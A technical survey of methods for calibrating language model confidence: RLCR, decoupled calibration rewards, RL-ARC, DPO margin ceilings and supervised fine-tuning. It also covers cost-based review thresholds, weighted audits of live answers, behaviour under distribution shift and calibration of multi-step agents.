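| RLVR with separate estimator | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
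| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR on HotpotQA and much better calibrated. The paper's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration holds only for the other datasets. On HotpotQA, RLVR lowered the ECE from the base model's 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose by 23 points. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%, and RLVR raised it to about 100%.

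Much of RLCR's gain on HotpotQA was available without retraining. Replacing the RLVR model's 100% confidence with 63% on every question would have cut its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23, and RLCR reached 0.21. RLCR also improved the ranking of answers by confidence, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, which adjusting the RLVR model's confidence couldn't have done. Better ranking also explains most of RLCR's advantage over the separate estimator on the other datasets, where the two had similar ECEs.

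An ECE of 0.21 is still high. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidences in competing answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model had to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also helped other models, but by different amounts. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with RLVR.

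Among the models trained on mathematics, a version of RLCR that first learned from 500 example analyses had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. The researchers read its replies and found that it often reached the correct answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

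### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Damani and colleagues' proof says that the best possible RLCR model is as accurate as the best possible RLVR model. It doesn't say that training will find that model. Other researchers who compared the two methods on mathematics often found a larger loss of accuracy:

| Study and model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% |
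| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1% | 10.6% |

The tests differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. RLCR has the lower accuracy in every row, by 0.2 to 7.4 points. Both later papers propose rival methods, so their versions of RLCR may be less carefully tuned than the original. Asking for a confidence figure also accounts for part of the gap for Qwen3-8B. The RLVR model's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4% when it had to state its confidence, which left it only 0.9 points above RLCR.

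#### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy falls because, in an overconfident model, the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions. A gradient is the direction in which an objective improves fastest, and training moves the model's parameters along it.

Let R(y) be 1 if response y is correct and 0 if not, and φ(y) the confidence attached to that response. The model's confidence on a question is the average of φ over the responses it might give. Measured in a suitable way, the overlap between the two gradients is

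overlap = −s × Cov(R, φ)

Here s, the rate at which the calibration loss rises with confidence, is positive if the model is overconfident. The covariance is positive under the argument's assumption that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The overlap is then negative.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, with 95% confidence, and wrongly 40% of the time, with 85% confidence. Its average confidence is 91%, far above its 60% accuracy. If the confidence attached to each response is fixed, the model can lower its average confidence only by giving wrong answers more often.

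The mathematics doesn't show that accuracy has to fall. Even when the gradients of two objectives partly oppose each other, a third direction can improve both. A model that states its confidence can keep the same answers and report lower confidence in them, which RLCR is meant to teach.

The proof also treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as a fixed target, although training changes it. If the accuracy of the model in the example rises to 70%, its average confidence rises to 92%, but the gap between the two shrinks from 31 points to 22, so the model is less miscalibrated.

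A simpler explanation is that RLCR gives one reward to the whole response. At 10% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one earns −0.01. Good reasoning followed by a badly chosen confidence therefore earns little more than bad reasoning, so the model gets a weaker signal about how to reason.

#### Separate rewards

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens of each response only for correctness, and the tokens of the confidence figure only for being close to a target.

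The model answers each training question eight times. The target confidence for each response is the average of its own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the eight responses that were right. If six are right, the target is 87.5% for a right response and 37.5% for a wrong one. Including the group's share makes the signal less noisy than the individual outcome alone, while including the individual outcome trains the model to distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones.

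On five mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| The same method with one combined reward | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last row is the best evidence for separation, because that run kept the rest of the method and was worse on both measures. The benefit over RLCR is mainly in accuracy, since the two ECEs are close. The same pattern held for Qwen3-14B and on three programming tests. Ranking also improved. On MATH-500, the largest of the five mathematics tests, AUROC was 0.861 with separate rewards, 0.782 with RLCR and 0.475 with RLVR.

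Ma and colleagues prove that separately trained confidence will be calibrated if the reward comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, but their reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which isn't strictly proper. In the example with six right responses out of eight, a model that can't distinguish the right responses from the wrong ones maximizes its reward by stating 87.5% every time, although it is right only 75% of the time. With squared distance, the best figure would be 75%.

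Separate rewards seem to work best when the model learns to answer and to estimate its confidence at the same time. Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence figures. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08. But its AUROC was only 0.53, so its confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

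The evidence so far suggests that RLCR often lowers accuracy somewhat in practice, and that this drop is avoidable. All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the drop would be for a frontier model.

### Confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC, which Lee and Lee published in October 2026, has the model report a second figure, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. It keeps RLCR's reward and subtracts a penalty. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the two figures when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Two weights scale these penalties.

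After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 56.5% on mathematics, close to RLVR's 56.9% and above RLCR's 54.8%. On other subjects, calibration also improved:

| Model | ECE, RLCR → RL-ARC | AUROC, RLCR → RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

The ranking on unfamiliar subjects didn't improve for two of the three models, so RL-ARC may mostly have made them more cautious in general. The reward favours caution. If both weights were 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest reward by stating 54% confidence in its answer and 32% in its reasoning.

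An experiment that removed one penalty at a time supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.15 with only the penalty on wrong answers and 0.21 with only the penalty on right answers, the latter about the same as with RLCR. General caution helps on unfamiliar questions, where these models are overconfident, but it would harm an already calibrated model.

### Limiting preference margins

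Developers who train on preferences instead of verifiable rewards can limit the margin between preferred and rejected responses, which DPO otherwise keeps widening. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, with Δ as the margin that training has added and M as the ceiling, the loss on a pair is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−min(βΔ, M)))

Once βΔ reaches M, the loss is constant and the pair stops affecting the model. The ceiling depends on how unsure the original model was:

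M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the original model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling falls as H rises, from 3.8 when the original model gives one token all the probability to 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability.

In the ten-epoch experiment described earlier, the model with the ceiling made 35% fewer high-confidence errors after epoch 8 than the one trained with standard DPO, and was more accurate (47.6% versus 43.8%). But it made only slightly fewer such errors than before the experiment, so the ceiling mostly prevented new errors rather than correcting existing ones. After a single epoch, in tests from four starting models, the ceiling reduced high-confidence errors by only 2% to 11%. Stopping training early would also avoid most of the harm that the ceiling prevents.

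Calibration still got worse, though less than under standard DPO. The ceiling limits the margin between two whole responses, measured relative to the original model, so it doesn't tie the model's confidence in an answer to the chance that the answer is right.

### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

Developers can also leave the reinforcement learning unchanged and add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, which restores a log loss on the answers. Xie and colleagues recommend this because supervised training improved accuracy, calibration and ranking in their Qwen3-4B comparison.

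The effect of fine-tuning on accuracy depends on where the training examples come from. Fine-tuning the model on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered its accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%. The explanation given is that a model's own solutions disturb its way of reasoning less than someone else's do.

They then had the system look up a reference text for a TriviaQA question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0% or 100%. After supervised training, the same increase in threshold raised the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the system searched for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from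 searching every time.

Rescaling the original confidences could have provided some of this control by spreading out the crowded figures. It could not have improved the ranking, as supervised training did when it raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.829 to 0.908. However, the training covered the same tasks as the test, and the separate estimators above show how easily such gains disappear on new subjects.

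A system that searches only when the model's confidence is low will miss the questions the model gets confidently wrong. To catch those errors, it has to look up the facts every time. When the original Qwen3-4B was given a reference text for every question, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 54% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.158.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Before changing a model, testers should rule out errors in the answer key and the grading. If correct answers are marked wrong, any of these remedies would train the model to lower its confidence in them. The table lists the effects found so far, mostly in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

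| Diagnosis | Remedy | Accuracy | Calibration | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment removes most of the excess loss on separate questions | Temperature or Platt scaling, refitted for each kind of question | Same | Better | Same or nearly so |
| Right and wrong answers get the same confidence, and retraining isn't possible | Another source of confidence, or a separate estimator | Same | Better on familiar questions | Better on familiar questions |
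| Stated confidence is near 100% after RLVR, and the developer can repeat the training | RLCR, with separate rewards if accuracy falls | Same or lower | Better | Better |
| The reward model prefers confident wording | A corrected reward model | About the same | Better | Unclear |
| Confident errors increase with each epoch of preference training | Fewer epochs, or a ceiling on margins | Higher than after long standard training | Slightly better | Unclear |
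| Reinforcement learning is finished, but the weights are available | Supervised training that includes the model's own correct solutions | Slightly higher | Better | Better |
| The model gives the same wrong answer every time | A reference text for every question | Higher | Better | Slightly better |

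## Checking calibration while a model is in use

Calibration tests before release use questions with known answers. After release, the people who rely on a model seldom learn whether an answer was right. Their questions change over time, and the supplier may replace the model.

Users may not notice when a supplier replaces a model, because some model names refer to whichever version the supplier currently runs. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026), OpenAI's "gpt-4o-mini" was a name of this kind, whereas the name of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 included a date that identified one fixed version. The replacement may be worse calibrated even if it is more accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

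Further training can make an old threshold unreliable too. *Continual Calibration* (2026) kept one confidence threshold while fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on a series of tasks. The share of cases in which the correct answer passed the threshold fell by 25 percentage points. Recalibrating with 200 stored problems reduced the drop to 2 points.

### From costs to a review threshold

Suppose an answer is right with probability q. Acting on a wrong answer costs L, having a person review an answer costs c, and a reviewed answer is still wrong with probability r.

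- Acting without review costs (1 − q)L on average.
- Reviewing costs c + rL on average.

Acting on an answer without review is therefore cheaper if the probability q that it is correct exceeds 1 − r − c/L, a rule that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives for checking data extracted from documents. If an error costs L = 50, a review costs c = 2 and reviewers make no mistakes (r = 0), the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 96%. If 2% of reviewed answers are still wrong (r = 0.02), the threshold drops to 94% because review is worth less.

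The rule depends on the true probability q, but a system in use has only the model's confidence. If answers with confidence above 96% are right only 85% of the time, each one costs 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 on average, compared with 2 for a review. With 1,000 such answers a day, the overconfidence costs an extra 5,500 a day. The reviewers' corrections won't reveal the problem, because reviewers see only answers with confidence below the threshold.

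In an extreme case from Gupta's experiment on sorting IT support tickets into eight queues, GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples in its prompt, gave 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 45.9%. Sending a ticket to a person cost 1 and sending it to the wrong queue cost 5, so automatic routing was cheaper only when the model was more than 80% likely to be right. Routing every ticket automatically would have cost an average of 2.7 per ticket, compared with 1 for sending them all to people. Recalibration lowered every confidence score to 48%, which would have sent every ticket to a person, including those the model had sorted correctly.

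Underconfidence also wastes money. Gupta found that a threshold of 60% gave the lowest cost on graded tickets for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. A threshold of 80% would have been best if the classifier had been calibrated, but because it was underconfident, that threshold sent people many tickets the classifier could have handled. Choosing the threshold by measured cost avoided this problem, and on new tickets the 60% threshold cost 38% less than routing everything automatically.

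A single review threshold may not suit every kind of error. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. Their main scenario set a penalty of 100 for missing a dangerous day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With these penalties, a "safe" prediction needs review if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, while a "dangerous" prediction needs review only if that chance is above 33%.

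They also trained an estimator that combined six warning signs. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it led to higher costs (0.567 a day against 0.416). A 1% threshold requires risk estimates that are accurate near 1%, and AUROC doesn't measure that accuracy.

If reviewers can't check every answer below the threshold, they should start with those that have the largest expected saving, (1 − q − r)L − c. With perfect reviewers and a review cost of 2, checking an answer with a 10% chance of an error costing 50 saves 3 on average, while checking one with a 30% chance of an error costing 10 saves 1. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should also depend on whether a review can fix the problem.

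### Auditing a sample of answers

Only graded answers can show whether the confidence above the threshold is justified. An audit could work like this:

1. Record every question, answer and confidence, along with the model version and the prompt.
2. Each week or month, group the answers by confidence level.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, taking a larger share of the most confident answers.
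4. Have people grade the samples without seeing the confidence.
5. Weight each group by its share of all answers, and calculate accuracy, log loss and the number of high-confidence errors.
6. Run a fixed set of questions with known answers through the model. A change in these results points to a change in the model or its settings. If only the results on live questions change, the questions have probably changed.

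Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers in a week:

| Confidence | All answers | Graded | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 5,000 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 80% to 95% | 3,000 | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 95% or more | 2,000 | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The model got 81% of the graded answers right, but this overstates its overall accuracy because confident answers are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.2 × 90% = 73.5%. The audit also suggests the model made about 200 high-confidence errors that week. A simple random sample of 400 answers would have included only about 80 from the most confident group.

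To check whether 180 correct answers out of 200 could be bad luck, assume that the true accuracy is 95%:

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.0154

(0.90 − 0.95) / 0.0154 = −3.2

The observed accuracy is about three standard errors below the claimed accuracy. If the claim were true, only about 0.3% of such samples would contain 20 or more errors. The true accuracy is probably between 85% and 93%. Even at 93%, if each error costs 50, an unreviewed answer costs 3.5 on average, so people should review these answers until someone corrects the model's confidence.

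This calculation assumes the answers are independent. If the 200 questions were 50 groups of four near-copies, and the model always got all four right or all four wrong, the sample would be equivalent to only 50 independent answers. The standard error would double, and the gap would be 1.6 standard errors.

Higher confidence levels need larger samples. If a sample of 200 answers contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the sample can't confirm 99% accuracy. Confirming that takes about 300 answers without an error. Frequent audits also produce false alarms. A team that runs one test a month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Requiring a gap of three standard errors before raising an alarm avoids most false alarms.

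### Reading accuracy and loss together

Log loss and accuracy are easier to interpret alongside average confidence. Suppose a model starts with 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% right. The table shows four ways its results could change:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Confidence rises alone | 80% | 95% | 0.64 |
| Harder questions, and confidence adjusts | 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
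| Harder questions, and confidence doesn't adjust | 70% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Better overall, with a few severe errors | 90% | 90% | 0.35 |

Rising loss with steady accuracy suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it, because loss also rises when the model's confidence becomes less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones. The before-and-after test described earlier can distinguish the two causes.

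When accuracy and loss both get worse, the questions have probably become harder or changed in some other way. Average confidence then shows whether the model has adjusted, and often it hasn't adjusted enough. The commercial models that Moore tested were overconfident on hard tasks but underconfident on the easiest ones.

In the last row, both measures have improved. But suppose that 25 of the 1,000 answers had 99.9% confidence and five of those were wrong, while the rest had 90% confidence. A calibrated model would be wrong on about one in 1,000 answers given with 99.9% confidence, so five in 25 is alarming. Those five errors add only 0.035 to the average loss, too little to cancel the improvement elsewhere. The audit therefore needs to count high-confidence errors separately, and someone should read each one.

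### When the questions change

Early evidence on changed data came mostly from image classifiers. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse on changed data even when the model keeps some of its accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on the original data didn't always help. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues chose the temperature by minimizing a smooth version of ECE instead of log loss. This reduced ECE more than standard temperature scaling, particularly on distorted images.

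The largest recent test on language models is by Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They asked 13 models to state the probability that another model's answer was correct, in eight areas including mathematics, programming and summarization. They then fitted an adjustment in one area and applied it in another. Eight small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, gave these results:

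| Adjustment | ECE in the new area | Cases in which it made the Brier score worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | |
| Platt scaling, fitted in the old area | 0.37 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in the old area | 0.28 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 graded answers from the new area | 0.25 | 9% |

Platt scaling probably transferred worse because its offset moves confidence towards the accuracy in the area where it was fitted. It was also fitted on only 24 answers. The pattern looked similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested. Platt scaling fitted in another area raised its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while fitting on 16 local answers lowered it by the same amount.

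A few local grades are therefore more useful than many from elsewhere, although an ECE of 0.25 is still poor. Roitman cites a better result by Li and Yang, who recovered most of the lost calibration with 50 labelled examples from the new data.

A change in accuracy is a weak guide to whether an old adjustment still works. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, the difference in accuracy between two areas had a correlation of only 0.25 with the harm done by Platt scaling, with an interval that included zero. They also give an example of a model that gives half its answers 25% confidence and the other half 75%. These figures are exactly right on the old questions, but on the new ones, the 25% answers are right 75% of the time and the 75% answers are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both sets, but the calibration error rises from zero to 0.5.

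A threshold can fail badly on new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a small classifier to detect when a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Choosing a new threshold raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 14% to 87%, only one percentage point more than reversing every decision made with the old threshold would have given.

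How well a confidence score transfers to new data also depends on how it is computed. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) had a language model extract names from text and return them in a fixed data format. When the text changed to tweets, the average token probability stayed above 90% even for wrong outputs, apparently because most of the tokens were formatting. Scoring only the tokens of the extracted name was more robust. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that average token log-probability held up better on new questions than trained estimators, which learn what easy questions look like in one dataset.

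Some calibration methods transfer fairly well to data they were not fitted on. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that learns to estimate confidence from whether sampled answers agree. When the researchers fitted it on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it in others, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

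Automatically recalibrating on the latest data doesn't always help. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) followed models that predict clicks on advertisements. In one period, the models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many by Wednesday. Recalibrating on recent data cut ECE by up to 61% in some cases and did harm in others. A new adjustment should therefore be tested on recent answers that weren't used to fit it before it replaces the old one.

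A more cautious approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them all to people. When Yu and colleagues moved their river classifier to ten other stations, their detector flagged every case. This showed that the rivers were different, but not which predictions were wrong. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

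### Estimating accuracy without grading answers

Grading is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from confidence alone. The simplest method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. A model that averages 95% confidence would get an estimated accuracy of 95%, even if only 80% of its answers were right.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a better method, average thresholded confidence (ATC):

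1. Measure accuracy on old, graded questions. Suppose it is 80%.
2. Find the threshold that 80% of the old answers exceed. Suppose it is 90% confidence.
3. Count the share of new answers above that threshold. If it is 65%, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

ATC still works when a model is equally overconfident on old and new questions, because the threshold rises with the overconfidence. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points. Garg and colleagues applied temperature scaling before making the estimates. The ATC figures are for a version that uses the spread of the probabilities instead of the highest probability.

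| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, collected differently | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Living things, with unfamiliar kinds in each class | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, with unfamiliar kinds in each class | 29.9 | 18.3 |

Both methods did worst on unfamiliar kinds of inputs, where an estimate would be most useful. These were small classifiers, and ATC would fail more badly on a language model whose confidence had changed. For example, if a new version gives every answer 99% confidence, all its answers exceed the old threshold of 90%, and ATC estimates 100% accuracy regardless of the model's actual accuracy.

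No method can avoid this problem without assumptions about how the data changed. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple example. Suppose all the new questions look the same to the system, and the model is right on either 25% or 75% of them. Without grades, no method can tell these two possibilities apart, so any method must report the same confidence in both, and that figure will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

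Agreement between models or between samples is an alternative to confidence, but it fails when the models or samples make the same mistakes. On the Amazon reviews, an estimate based on how often two separately trained models disagreed was off by 17.9 points. In Gupta's experiment, agreement among eight combinations of language model and prompt separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.77. Huang and colleagues found that assistants often repeat their confident errors, so resampling one assistant is riskier still.

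These estimates are still useful as warnings. A sudden change in average confidence, agreement or the mix of topics is a good reason to grade more answers, but stable figures aren't evidence that accuracy is stable.

### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running a program. An early mistake can affect every later step. For example, an agent paying an invoice might misread the account number with 99% confidence and then do everything else correctly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that measuring calibration only on the final answer misses such errors. It can show that the agent was too confident in the payment, but not that the error began with the account number. It also misses harmful actions in tasks that end well, such as sending a customer's data to the wrong person before finding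 the right one.

Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't give calibrated confidence in the task. If an agent has a 95% chance of success at each of 20 steps and needs all of them, multiplying gives 36%, but this is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

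P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two steps succeeds half the time, 50% confidence in each is calibrated, and multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 50% if both steps depend on the same guess (ρ = 1) and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails (ρ = −1). In simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation for both models they tested, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance that all the steps would succeed. The formula doesn't apply to agents that can recover from a failed step.

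Agents usually overestimate their own chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success and succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though not always significantly. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

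Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but the models succeeded on only 31% of the tasks. No measure of uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. At the end, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 but was still far too high, with an ECE of 0.34. They attribute the late improvement to agents often switching to a new line of search, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant.

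For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend restarting the agent when its final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped midway. A threshold of 90% on final confidence caught 76% of failures. Early confidence was more informative in programming tasks, where the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78. They suggest this is because changes to files persist, making it harder to start again in a new direction.

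Restarting also can't undo a payment or a sent message, so agents that take such actions need checks along the way. Auditors should measure calibration separately at fixed points, such as after 10, 20 and 40 steps. If tasks given 70% confidence succeed 80% of the time at step 10 and 60% at step 40, combining equal numbers of both gives 70% and hides the overconfidence at step 40. Lin and colleagues found this masking in real runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone, so a review threshold for an irreversible action should be based on graded examples of that action. L should include the losses from everything that depends on the action.
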